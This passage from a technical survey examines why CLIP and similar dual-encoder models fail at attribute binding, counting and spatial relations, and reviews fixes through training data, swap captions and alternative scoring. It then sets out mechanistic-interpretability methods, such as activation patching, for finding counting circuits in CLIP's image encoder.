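where $\hat g(y)$ and $\hat g(y')$ are the embeddings of the caption and its swap, scaled to length 1. The first step is the inequality that earlier limited how far apart "three" and "four" could score. The second holds because each caption lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral one, so they can't be more than twice that distance apart. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, $\delta$ averages 0.112, which gives a ceiling of about 0.95.

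To see how close real models come to this ceiling, Lo measured the text encoders of 18 models on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. The table gives averages for five of the models. ALIGN and SigLIP 2 are contrastive models like CLIP, and NegCLIP is CLIP trained further with swap captions.

| Text encoder | Distance between caption and swap | Ceiling | Share of ceiling used |
|---|---|---|---|
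| ALIGN base | 0.195 | 0.789 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.237 | 0.936 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.293 | 1.131 | 26% |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.299 | 0.940 | 32% |
| NegCLIP | 0.320 | 0.916 | 35% |

All 18 models used between 25% and 35% of the ceiling, so the need to keep similar captions together doesn't stop them from binding. Even the distance of 0.237 would allow a binding margin far larger than CLIP needs if its image and text embeddings were better aligned. The distance may partly reflect word order rather than meaning, since the swap caption mentions the colours in a different order.

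These measurements cover only pairs of coloured objects and one wording of the neutral caption, not relations or counting. On SugarCrepe, Lo found that accuracy across 14 models rose from 58% on the tenth of items whose right and wrong captions were closest to 93% on the tenth whose captions were furthest apart. Items that swap two objects had the smallest average distance between captions, 0.27, and the lowest accuracy, 65%. Across the five types of item, the correlation between average distance and accuracy was 0.99, but five points are few, and captions that introduce a new word are also easier for other reasons. The distance had a correlation of only 0.07 with models' overall accuracy, so it was useless for comparing them.

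## How changes to data, training and scoring affect the failures

A dual encoder can represent which colour belongs to which shape, but CLIP's training does little to encourage this. If that is the main problem, different data or a different loss should help. If the problem is comparing a single image vector with a single text vector, computing the score differently may help without retraining the model. Researchers have tried all three. A higher test result alone is limited evidence of improvement, because a model trained against one kind of wrong caption may learn to reject only that kind. Gains on combinations, relations or numbers left out of training are better evidence.

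### Small models that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects. Objects varied in two or three concepts with up to 50 values each, so there were between 400 and 125,000 possible objects per experiment. They kept some objects out of training and built the test scenes only from those.

The scene encoder reads a list of codes instead of a picture. The list gives each object a start marker, codes for its values, such as red and cube, and an end marker. The other encoder reads a query that names either one value or one whole object. Each encoder has about 20 million parameters and outputs 512 numbers, the same output size as CLIP's ViT-B/32. Training ran for 50,000 steps with 1,024 new scenes per step, about 51 million in total.

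The models needed less data to recognise the colours and shapes of unseen objects than to learn which colour went with which shape (binding). Binding accuracy stayed near that of a bag-of-concepts model until training covered enough of the possible objects, then rose sharply.

| Possible objects | Share needed in training | Number of objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | about 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | about 750 |
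| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

As the set of possible objects grows, a model needs to train on a smaller share of them, but more in total, to generalise to the rest. This may help to explain why CLIP failed on new combinations after *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* fine-tuned it on 14 of 24 coloured shapes. Fourteen is probably too few for training to favour a general rule over memorising.

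To find out what rule the successful models had learned, the team looked for a formula that predicts a scene's embedding from its concepts. Let $c_{ik}$ be the value of concept $k$ in object $i$. The formula that worked best was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbf u_{k,c_{ik}}+\prod_{i=1}^{2}\prod_{k=1}^{2}\mathbf v_{i,k,c_{ik}}$$

where the products are element by element. The sum records which values are present. The product records how they combine, because each value has one vector for the first object and another for the second. For a red cube and a blue sphere, it multiplies "red, first", "cube, first", "blue, second" and "sphere, second", and swapping the colours changes two of the four factors. With a single vector for red, the swap would only reorder the factors and leave the product unchanged.

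The sum alone recovered concepts but not objects, while the full formula also recovered unseen objects. Across about 500 models, the formula tended to fit better for models that bound new objects well, though the link was weaker for the largest set of objects. This correlation doesn't show that the encoders literally multiply vectors.

The lists of codes could explain part of the result, since they separate the objects and put them in order. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a scene encoder trained on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders. The formula still recovered unseen objects, even with noisy pictures and overlapping squares.

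These results don't show that more web data would teach CLIP to bind attributes to objects. The training used deliberately altered and swapped objects as wrong answers, which CLIP's batches seldom contain. Every attribute value was about equally common, and the queries described the objects completely. The experiments also didn't cover relations or counting. CLIP's 400 million captions probably mention most of CLEVR's 24 coloured shapes, so low coverage of single objects is unlikely to explain its failure on that dataset. CLIP may have seen too few scenes in which a caption fully describes two objects and a wrong caption swaps their attributes.

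### What captions leave out

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, suspect that neither the loss nor the architecture fully explains the failure. They note that earlier fixes to both did not entirely solve the problem, and look for the cause in properties of the training data.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captions follow the ordinary rules of conversation, so they omit what people don't bother to write. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters. Similarly, "a group of cats" is usually enough, and writing "six cats" requires counting them.

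The team searched the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images, for words that signal four kinds of reasoning. Many matches were false, as with "right of way", so they checked samples of 100 by hand and estimated how many captions described something visible. They then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. The counting test uses CountBench's photographs with short captions such as "3 light bulbs", and the spatial test uses part of What'sUp. All figures are percentages.

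| Kind of reasoning | LAION captions with a matching word | Estimated true share | Accuracy, ViT-B/32 | Accuracy, ViT-H/14 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 8.8 | 1.7 | 43.4 | 60.0 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Before and after | 0.9 | 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

Counting is the most common of the four and the only one on which the models did much better than guessing. For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions.

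Across 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to two billion image-text pairs, more data and larger networks improved accuracy on counting but not on position. Extrapolating the trend suggests that matching people at counting would take several orders of magnitude more computation. By contrast, size barely affected the original CLIP models' scores on CLEVR Counts. CountBench's pictures come from LAION, which may make them easier for models trained on that dataset. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered ViT-B/32's counting accuracy from 43.4% to 23.3%.

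Four kinds of reasoning are too few to show that frequency causes accuracy, especially as the tests differ in difficulty. Kamath and colleagues note that colours are also easier because a black shoe and a black horse look alike in colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually.

The rarity of captions that state a number also can't fully explain the counting failures. An estimated 1.7% of two billion captions state one, which is more than 30 million. With the counting loss, about 200,000 checked pictures were enough to raise CLIP's CountBench score to 75.9%. A few million captions about position might therefore be enough to teach CLIP position, if training made the position matter.

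Different instructions can at least produce captions that mention positions and counts more often. When the team asked people to caption 100 COCO photographs with COCO's original instructions, 8% of the captions described a position and 23% a count. With instructions written for a newer dataset, which asked for both, the figures rose to 21% and 43%.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers in words, on about 26,000 examples raised its score on the counting test from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7% when 6.9% did. The difference between the two fine-tuned scores is about 19 of the 507 pictures, which could be chance. The result is also weak evidence about models like CLIP, which compare an image vector with a text vector.

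### Training with swap captions

A more direct approach is to add the kinds of wrong captions that are rare in CLIP's training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on COCO photographs, with word-swapped captions among the wrong answers. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) compared NegCLIP with other versions of ViT-B/32 on three tests.

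In SugarCrepe's swap items, the model chooses the right caption out of two. BiVLC, also based on COCO, has two pictures and two captions per item and uses the group score. BiSCoR-Ctrl, the team's own test, uses the group score on pairs of CLEVR scenes that differ only in one swap of colour, size, material or quantity. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Version of CLIP | SugarCrepe, swaps | BiVLC, swaps | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
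|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO, ordinary loss | 68.9 | 20.9 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO plus generated wrong captions and pictures | 72.0 | 27.9 | 1.9 |
| NegCLIP | 76.6 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| TripletCLIP, also trained with hard wrong captions | 71.9 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

NegCLIP gained 13 points on SugarCrepe's swaps, more than twice the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs. On BiVLC, where the model must also choose the right picture for each caption, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. So part of NegCLIP's advantage on SugarCrepe may come from learning to recognize wrong captions by their wording. Text-only results on that benchmark showed that this is possible.

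Extra training made no real difference on the CLEVR scenes. The scores are far below the chance level of 16.7%, so the models must consistently favour one picture or one caption in each pair, as CLIP seemed to on Winoground. The share of items with $d>0$ would show whether that preference hides a small improvement in binding.

NegCLIP's training changed its text encoder. Of the 18 models that Lo measured, NegCLIP came closest to its ceiling on the separation between a caption and its swap, without moving either much further from the neutral caption. Four lighter methods add a small set of trainable weights to CLIP, and three of them did not increase this separation relative to their loss of similarity to the neutral caption.

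Lo also summarises a companion study of how binding depends on the share of swap captions in training. When the share was small, binding rose in proportion to it, and giving the relevant comparisons more weight in the loss had a similar effect to adding more swaps. Some of the learned models scored the swap above the right caption. This fits Lo's proof that a reversed preference adds almost nothing to the loss when swaps are rare.

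### Giving the model objects to match

A model can learn from wrong captions only what they contain, so some researchers instead change how images and captions are compared during training. *OC-CLIP* (Assouel et al., 2024) first turns the caption into a scene graph, a list of its objects with their attributes and relations. A binding module matches each part of this graph to a part of the image, and the score compares the two structures. Relations in the caption constrain where the matching objects can be. The later version, *Object-centric binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, presents the design as an alternative to ever more elaborate wrong captions.

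Matching by objects removes the need to encode the whole scene in one vector that works for any caption. But it also gives the model a division of the scene into objects, which CLIP would have to learn. An improvement would show that matching by objects helps, but not that ordinary contrastive training can produce that division.

The method in Pham (2026), *No Hard Negatives Required*, adds no computation when the model is used. During training, standard language software extracts short, single-concept phrases from each caption, and additional losses align these phrases with the image. For each phrase, a weighted average over the patches, with no trainable parameters, produces an image vector focused on that concept. The paper reports the best results so far on standard tests of compositionality, without a loss in zero-shot accuracy. Pham attributes the original failure to the encoders completely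 losing the information needed for binding. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that each object's colour can be recovered from CLIP's final embeddings with probes, though the lost information could be the kind that would let a general rule emerge.

### Changing only the score

If CLIP's encoders already hold what binding needs, a better way of comparing them should be enough. Miranda and colleagues tested this with a procedure that trains nothing:

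1. Cut the image into crops of various sizes and shapes.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
3. Embed every crop and phrase with CLIP, and find the best-matching crop for each phrase.
4. Average the scores of these matches.

In a picture of a black cat and a white dog, no crop matches "white cat" well, so the swapped caption gets a lower average. The table shows group scores on BiSCoR-Ctrl for CLIP and two newer contrastive models, first with ordinary scoring, then with the crops.

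| What the caption swaps | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Perception Encoder ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.5 → 76.5 | 5.9 → 91.3 | 6.0 → 96.2 |
| Material | 0.7 → 15.7 | 7.7 → 55.5 | 2.4 → 91.7 |
| Size | 0.2 → 4.7 | 10.9 → 16.9 | 6.6 → 18.1 |
| Quantity | 3.3 → 2.5 | 9.4 → 15.3 | 4.4 → 19.7 |

The gains for colour are very large, and they come without training on CLEVR or on swaps. Even the strongest model stayed around or below chance on size and quantity. Cropping discards much of the information needed to judge them. After resizing, a small sphere that fills its crop can look like a large one, and a picture of five cubes contains many regions with exactly three.

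The result is also weaker evidence about how CLIP represents whole scenes than it seems. The encoder processes each crop as a new image, and a crop of the cat contains no dog whose colour it could confuse with the cat's. The procedure replaces binding with recognising single objects, which CLIP already did well. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* uses the same kind of procedure and reports that processing the crops is essential for the gains. So the failure does arise when the encoder compresses a whole picture into one vector for matching, but the success with crops can't show that the vector still contains the pairings.

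A second experiment comes closer to testing that. The team froze CLIP and trained a small transformer to score how well a caption matches a picture, using CLIP's patch and word vectors and no cropping. The transformer has four layers and 13.3 million parameters, 8.8% as many as CLIP. As a control, they gave the same transformer only CLIP's final image and text embeddings. The table shows results on the same tests as before.

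| What the added transformer reads | Training data | SugarCrepe, swaps | BiVLC, swaps | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | none | 63.3 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| The two final embeddings | COCO | 63.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Patch and word vectors | COCO | 76.3 | 24.0 | 15.1 |
| Patch and word vectors | COCO plus generated wrong captions and pictures | 77.1 | 39.0 | 13.2 |

The extra layers helped with swaps only when they received the image patches and words as input. Training on COCO alone, without deliberate swaps, matched NegCLIP's result on SugarCrepe's swaps. Adding generated wrong captions and pictures to the training raised the score on BiVLC but lowered it on the unfamiliar CLEVR scenes, perhaps because they encouraged shortcuts.

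Despite the tenfold rise, the group score after transfer to CLEVR is 15.1%, still slightly below chance, so the transformer may mostly have removed CLIP's fixed preferences. The same method raised the Perception Encoder's score from 8.5% to 30.0%, which is above chance but still poor.

The control, which was trained on photographs and used final embeddings, did not improve on CLEVR. This is consistent with the result for the linear correction, which also used final embeddings and did not generalise to coloured shapes missing from its training data. The patch vectors seem to hold the binding information in a form that generalises somewhat better.

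This improvement requires more computation. A dual encoder can embed a million pictures once and compare them with any new caption using very little compute, whereas the added transformer has to run again for every picture-caption pair.

### Making words compete for regions

*BindCLIP* adds a constraint to this kind of scoring. When a transformer's attention links words to patches, each word spreads its weight independently, so "red" and "blue" can both settle on the same cube. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BindCLIP*, give every patch a limited capacity instead. Let $\tilde C_{tp}$ measure how well word $t$ fits patch $p$, and let $Q_{tp}$ be the weight that the word places on the patch. The scorer finds the plan

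$$Q^*=\arg\max_{Q\in\,\mathcal U(r,c)}\ \sum_{t,p}Q_{tp}\,\tilde C_{tp}+\epsilon H(Q)$$

where $\mathcal U(r,c)$ contains the plans in which word $t$ hands out a total of $r_t$ and patch $p$ receives a total of $c_p$. The entropy $H(Q)$ rewards plans that spread the weight, and $\epsilon$ sets how much that counts. Weight that "red" places on a patch leaves less room there for "blue".

The scorer takes two candidate captions at once and gives each the same total weight, so a longer caption has no advantage. Most of the weight goes to the words that differ between the captions. The scorer then compares where in the image those words matched with where the shared words matched, and adds the result to the usual difference between CLIP's matching scores for the two captions. CLIP, a ViT-L/14 with larger input images, stays frozen. The 521,475 new parameters were trained on COCO images with eight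 kinds of wrong caption, including ones with swapped roles, replaced attributes or changed positions.

| Test | Items | CLIP | BindCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 28,748 | 61.6 | 63.5 |
| ARO, relations | 23,937 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 666 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced relations | 1,406 | 66.9 | 71.4 |
| What'sUp, single photographs | 820 | 27.7 | 29.1 |
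| What'sUp, both photographs of a pair | 410 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The gains are small, and those for swapped attributes and for single What'sUp photographs are within the margin of error. On the strictest What'sUp measure, BindCLIP got both photographs right in 17 pairs instead of 4, but guessing independently among four captions would give about 26. On new COCO pictures with the eight kinds of wrong caption used in training, accuracy rose by up to 21.9 points. The scorer's learning evidently applies mostly to the kinds of wrong caption it trained on.

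Song and colleagues tested whether a simpler way of using image patches would work as well as BindCLIP. Adding an untrained comparison of words with patches to CLIP's score raised accuracy on SugarCrepe by 1.8 points, compared with 0.9 for BindCLIP. But most of that gain came from the length cue in SugarCrepe's captions, and the advantage disappeared on pairs of equal length. On equal-length pairs with a replaced relation, the untrained comparison scored 4.1 points below CLIP, while BindCLIP scored 3.4 points above it.

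To test what the plan for assigning words to patches contributes, the team replaced it with one that kept every word's and every patch's total but ignored which word fitted which patch. Accuracy fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points on the four spatial kinds of wrong caption and by at most 2.6 points on the other four. On ARO, scores fell by 1.0 point on relations and rose by 0.9 on attributes. The assignment of words to patches matters for position, but it accounts for less than a third of the gain on ARO's relations and none of the gain on attributes.

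None of the eight kinds of wrong caption changes a number, and matching words to image regions wouldn't be enough for counting. The word "red" can be matched to the red cube, but "four" doesn't describe any single patch, so a scorer would still have to work out how many separate objects the matching patches cover.

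## What a circuit for counting or relations would have to do

Working out how many separate objects the matching patches cover is only one step in counting. Listing all the steps that CLIP's image encoder would have to perform shows what to look for inside the network and which simpler computation might be mistaken for each step.

### Heads, layers and the running state

Write $r_p^{(\ell)}$ for the running state (the residual stream) at position $p$ going into layer $\ell$, $a_{h,p}^{(\ell)}$ for what head $h$ adds there, and $b_p^{(\ell)}$ for what the feed-forward network adds. Then

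$$r_p^{(\ell+1)}=r_p^{(\ell)}+\sum_h a_{h,p}^{(\ell)}+b_p^{(\ell)}$$

Because the state is a sum, a researcher can replace one earlier part's contribution and leave the others unchanged. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses such replacements to define circuits. It treats heads and feed-forward networks as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one part's output enters another part's input. A circuit is a subset of these edges. It is faithful to a task if the network still does the task almost as well when only those edges carry their normal signal and all the others carry the signal from a corrupted picture. ViT-B/32 has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks. Żukowska and colleagues let all the heads in a layer share one receiving node, which leaves about 2,000 edges.

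Let $t(x)=m(x,y_3)-m(x,y_2)$ measure how much better the caption "three apples" matches a picture $x$ than "two apples" does. With the normalising factors held fixed, $t(x)$ is a sum with one term for each part that writes to the class token. The terms show which parts directly raise $t(x)$, but not which parts supplied them with the number.

### What differs from a language model

Researchers developed most circuit methods on language models, where each word can draw only on itself and earlier words. In a vision transformer, every position can draw on every other in every layer, and Joseph notes that this can make it unclear which way information flows. By the middle layers, a patch of plain background could hold the total number of objects. Patches can also draw on the class token, so information may pass into it and back out. Each head in ViT-B/32 has 2,500 attention weights per image.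 *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the large number of patches as one reason circuits are hard to find in vision models.

The encoder also takes its output from one fixed position. It discards the patches' states after the last layer, so information left only in them can't affect the matching score.

A language model ends with a table that has one row per word, so a researcher can check which words an intermediate state makes most likely. Images have no such vocabulary. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing" or "bird". In CLIP, one can instead compare internal states with caption embeddings, but *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* cites evidence that these states only begin to align with the output at around layer 9 of 12. The useful label for number is the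 difference between the embeddings of "three apples" and "two apples", since "three apples" alone would mostly pick out states that encode apples.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) break CLIP's feed-forward outputs into learned features. Instead of using captions, they label each feature with the annotated concepts that tend to be present when it is active. Finding a feature for "three" this way would require annotations that include counts.

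### Counting red apples

The apples in the benchmark described earlier are 24 to 34 pixels wide, about the width of a ViT-B/32 patch. So an apple usually spans several patches, and one patch can hold parts of two apples.

The encoder first has to group the patches that cover the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of patch states to predict whether both patches lie on the same object. For CLIP's ViT-L, the best probe was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". On the vision transformer they studied most closely, the best probe multiplies the two states together. Attention heads score pairs of positions in the same way, so a head could use this information.

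Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this signal fades with distance, including in CLIP, as one would expect if the encoder relies partly on similarity between neighbouring patches. In DINO models, which learn from images without captions, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. If CLIP shares this weakness, it would have difficulty separating several apples in one picture. Singal's check on CLIP used only one layer and one probe.

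**Selecting and counting once.** Next, the encoder has to mark the red apples and give each the same weight, whether it covers one patch or four. One way is to divide each patch's vote by the number of marked patches on the same apple. If $S$ is the set of marked patches and $k_p$ is that number for patch $p$, the count is

$$N=\sum_{p\in S}\frac{1}{k_p}$$

If each patch contributes one over the number of patches its object covers, the contributions sum to the number of objects. For example, an apple covering four patches and another covering two give $4\cdot\tfrac14+2\cdot\tfrac12=2$. If the encoder mistakes the two apples for a single object, the sum is $6\cdot\tfrac16=1$, so errors in grouping patches into objects cause errors in the count.

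**Accumulating.** The class token then has to collect the votes, but an attention head takes a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1. If it drew only on the apples, it would produce the same average apple for two apples as for seven. The number gets through only if other positions also receive some weight. Suppose $n$ of the 50 positions carry one mark each, and the head weights a marked position $w$ times as heavily as any other. The marked positions then receive the share

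$$s(n)=\frac{nw}{nw+50-n}$$

With $w=10$, the share rises from 0.29 for two apples to 0.39 for three. With $w=1{,}000$, it rises only from 0.977 to 0.985. In this toy model, when a head picks out apples very sharply, the share barely changes with the number of apples. If the marks sit on every red patch instead of one per apple, the same head measures red area.

The encoder could also build up the count over several layers. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports patching experiments on vision-language models fine-tuned to count. The results suggest that larger counts may need more layers, though one model was an exception. ViT-B/32 has twelve layers for all the steps of the computation.

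**Matching the word.** Finally, the class token's state has to move the image embedding along the difference between the two captions' embeddings. CLIP's image and text encoders share no parts, so only the training loss can align their directions. Even a single network that processes both images and text may not link the two. In the model that Pang and colleagues examined, the attention heads for counting in pictures and in text did not overlap in about 74% of cases.

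Each step has a cheaper imitation, which suitable pictures can expose:

| Step | Shortcut | Pictures that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Group patches into apples | Link neighbouring patches that look alike | Apples that touch |
| Select the red apples | Mark anything red | Red pears among the apples |
| Count each apple once | Let every red patch vote, which measures area | Different numbers with the same total area |
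| Accumulate | Recognise a familiar layout, such as a triangle for three | Three apples in a row |
| Match "three" | Move the embedding towards "several" | Larger groups, such as five apples |

This list is a hypothesis about roles, and CLIP may fill them differently or not at all. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circle using a Fourier transform, where people might carry digits. They also report that single attention heads often serve several purposes, so one step on the list may not correspond to one head.

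### A cube to the left of a sphere

The first steps are easier for relations, because the encoder adds a position vector to every patch at the start, so a patch on the cube can hold both "cube" and its column in the grid. Pooling the patches into the class token is harder, because a plain sum doesn't preserve which object was on which side.

The encoder could avoid this by comparing the positions before pooling. ViT-B/32's grid has only seven columns, and a head could learn, for each column, to attend only to the columns to its left. The sphere's patches would then pick up "cube" only if the cube is on their left. A later head could pass this information to the class token. Alternatively, the class token could collect representations that already combine each object's identity with its side, like the products of vectors described earlier.

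Either way, the result has to be ordered, so that it favours "a cube to the left of a sphere" over the swapped caption.

| Step | Shortcut | Pictures that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Locate both objects | Locate only the more prominent one | The cube larger in half of the pictures, the sphere in the rest |
| Tie position to identity | Register that something is on each side | The same objects in the other order |
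| Compare positions | Check whether the cube is in the left half | Both objects in the right half |
| Write an ordered result | Prefer the more common phrase | Each order equally often |

### How to test a proposed circuit

Activation patching copies internal states between a model's runs on two pictures that differ in the property being studied, such as a clean picture with three apples and a corrupted one with two. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs them. Suppose the class token can count red apples only if the patches carry both a colour mark and an object mark. Restoring the colour mark alone then changes nothing, but corrupting either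 mark breaks the count. If two heads can each produce the count alone, restoring either one restores the count, and corrupting only one leaves it intact. Some language models have such backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one.

Ablation replaces a part's output with zero or with its average over many pictures. Later layers may never receive zero in normal use. If the output tracks number, its average over pictures of one to seven apples may resemble the output for four apples. Ablating the part would then do little harm on pictures of four apples, so the part would look unimportant there.

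A whole circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit carries the corrupted signal, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit carries it. The complete network passes both tests trivially, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, so the circuit should also be small. The way the test is run can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes keeping only the chosen edges from keeping every output of any part that has a chosen edge. The second method lets information travel along routes that aren't supposed to be part of the circuit.

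To show that a circuit for counting or relations is general, researchers would have to test it on new images. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the mechanism works elsewhere. Work by Żukowska and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a circuit is unique. When they searched for the same class's circuit using different samples of images, the circuits they found shared only 60 to 80% of their combined edges.

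### Two apples and three apples

Suppose a researcher suspects that ViT-B/32 computes a count. The test pictures, unlike those in the benchmark, centre each apple in its own patch so that no apple spans two patches. The two-apple picture $x_2$ has apples 30 pixels wide in patches A and B. The three-apple picture $x_3$ has apples 24.5 pixels wide in patches A, B and C. If the apples are discs, both pictures contain about 1,414 square pixels of apple.

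The first measurement involves no patching. The lead of "three" should be larger for $x_3$ than for $x_2$, and the difference $t(x_3)-t(x_2)$ equals $4d$, where $d$ is the quantity defined earlier for paired items. If CLIP responded only to area, $d$ would be about zero and the experiment would end here. If $d$ is clearly positive, one can copy states from $x_3$ into the run on $x_2$ and measure the recovery

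$$R=\frac{t(\text{patched})-t(x_2)}{t(x_3)-t(x_2)}$$

which is 0 if copying changes nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of a third apple.

Copying a patch's state before the first layer is the same as pasting in that square of the picture. This makes it possible to check for an effect of outline length, which matching the areas doesn't control for. The table gives the expected recovery in two cases, one where $t$ follows the number of apples and one where it rises in proportion to the total length of their outlines.

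| Patches copied | Apples | Area (square pixels) | Outline (pixels) | $R$ for number | $R$ for outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1,414 | 188 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1,885 | 265 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 2 | 943 | 154 | 0 | −0.8 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1,414 | 231 | 1 | 1 |

Copying A and B is the most informative test, because it shrinks the apples without changing their number.

Deeper in the network, the location of the number should change. If the encoder marks each apple once and the class token then collects the marks, the recovery should look like this:

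| Where the copying happens | Patch C | Patches A and B | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | about 1 | about 0 | exactly 0 |
| Middle layers, before collection | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Late layers, after collection | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 |
| After the last layer | exactly 0 | exactly 0 | exactly 1 |

The exact values hold for any vision transformer that passes the first check, even one that only measures outlines, because the class token starts out the same for every picture and its final state determines the embedding. Evidence for a count therefore has to come from the layers in between, together with the check on A and B.

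Real results may be messier than the table predicts. The counting network that Huang and Chang patched reached 100% accuracy on black squares and rectangles, which black area alone can't explain, since three black patches could be one rectangle or three squares. In early layers, copying the state of a missing object into the picture without it raised the answer from one to two, as the table predicts for patch C. But for a picture with three objects, copying the states of one or two of them into a picture that showed only one never raised the answer above two. Middle-layer patches in that network also seem to carry some information about the total, so copying A and B might give a recovery above zero too.

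A recovery of about 0.5 is ambiguous, because a patch that destroys all information about number could also leave $t$ halfway between its values for the two pictures. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the score of each answer separately. Here, the score for "three apples" should rise and the score for "two apples" should fall.

To show that the late state holds a number and not just a memory of one picture, a researcher could copy it from a picture of three apples in a row or of three pears. Copying the whole state would also copy the information about pears, so the researcher might copy only the part along a "three minus two" direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that this can give a false positive. The direction may combine a component that distinguishes the pictures but affects nothing later with an unrelated component that does affect the output. Patching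 along that direction then changes the answer, even though the network doesn't normally use it to count. A circuit found with two and three apples should also work for five and six.

### When there is no behaviour to explain

The recovery formula divides by $4d$, so when CLIP's scores don't separate the two pictures, $d$ is close to zero and $R$ mostly reflects noise. Left and right have the same problem, because CLIP is at chance on two-way tests and there is no ability to trace.

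Żukowska and colleagues search for circuits only on images that the model classifies correctly, which makes sense for a class that it usually recognises. This doesn't solve the problem on a two-way test where the model performs at chance, because selecting correct answers then keeps the half that it got right by luck. If CLIP preferred "left", the selection would keep the images where "left" was right, and the search would find the parts of the model responsible for that preference.

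Counting is less clear. CLIP beats guessing on CountBench, so there is some behaviour to explain, but it may be estimating area or density. For colours and shapes, probes recover pairings that the matching score misses, so some of the steps could work even though the last one fails. Researchers can search for a circuit behind those steps without claiming to explain a correct answer.

### What to study instead

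One option is to find where the information disappears by training probes on the patches' states, the class token's state in each layer and the final embedding. The probes would predict the number of apples, for example, or which object is on the left. A sharp drop in accuracy between two stages would suggest where the loss occurs. This works only if the pictures are hard enough that the probes don't succeed at every stage. *Counting Circuits* notes that a linear probe can count simple synthetic images with over 99% accuracy before a vision-language model has processed them.

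Another option is to treat CLIP and a trained probe as one system and explain the probe's output. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a state's projection onto a probe as a possible measure for patching. For a red cube, one could patch CLIP's heads and see which ones change the probe's colour prediction. This would show how the pairing of colour and shape reaches the embedding, but not how CLIP matches captions, since the matching score depends on other directions.

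The third option is to study a model trained to succeed. Paiss and colleagues retrained CLIP to count, so their model has an ability that a circuit search could explain. The circuit may be a product of the extra training, but because the retrained model has the same layers as the original, researchers can copy states from one into the other. If the retrained model's later layers can count using states from the original's middle layers, the original already had the early steps and lacked the final ones. For relations, someone would first have to train a dual encoder that reliably tells left from right on new pairs of objects.

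## What has been found inside CLIP's image encoder and similar models

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained CLIP's image encoder further to judge whether two objects are the same, then traced how the retrained encoder did it. Other studies examine CLIP without further training, but each covers only part of what a model would need to count or tell left from right.

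### A relation that CLIP learned

In the simpler of the two tasks, a picture shows two small coloured shapes on a white background, and the answer is "same" if both colour and shape match. The harder task shows two pairs of shapes, and the model must judge each pair and then decide whether the two judgements agree. The answer is "same" if one pair is two red circles and the other is two green stars. It is also "same" if one pair is a red circle and a blue star and the other is a green square and a pink square, because both pairs are mismatched.

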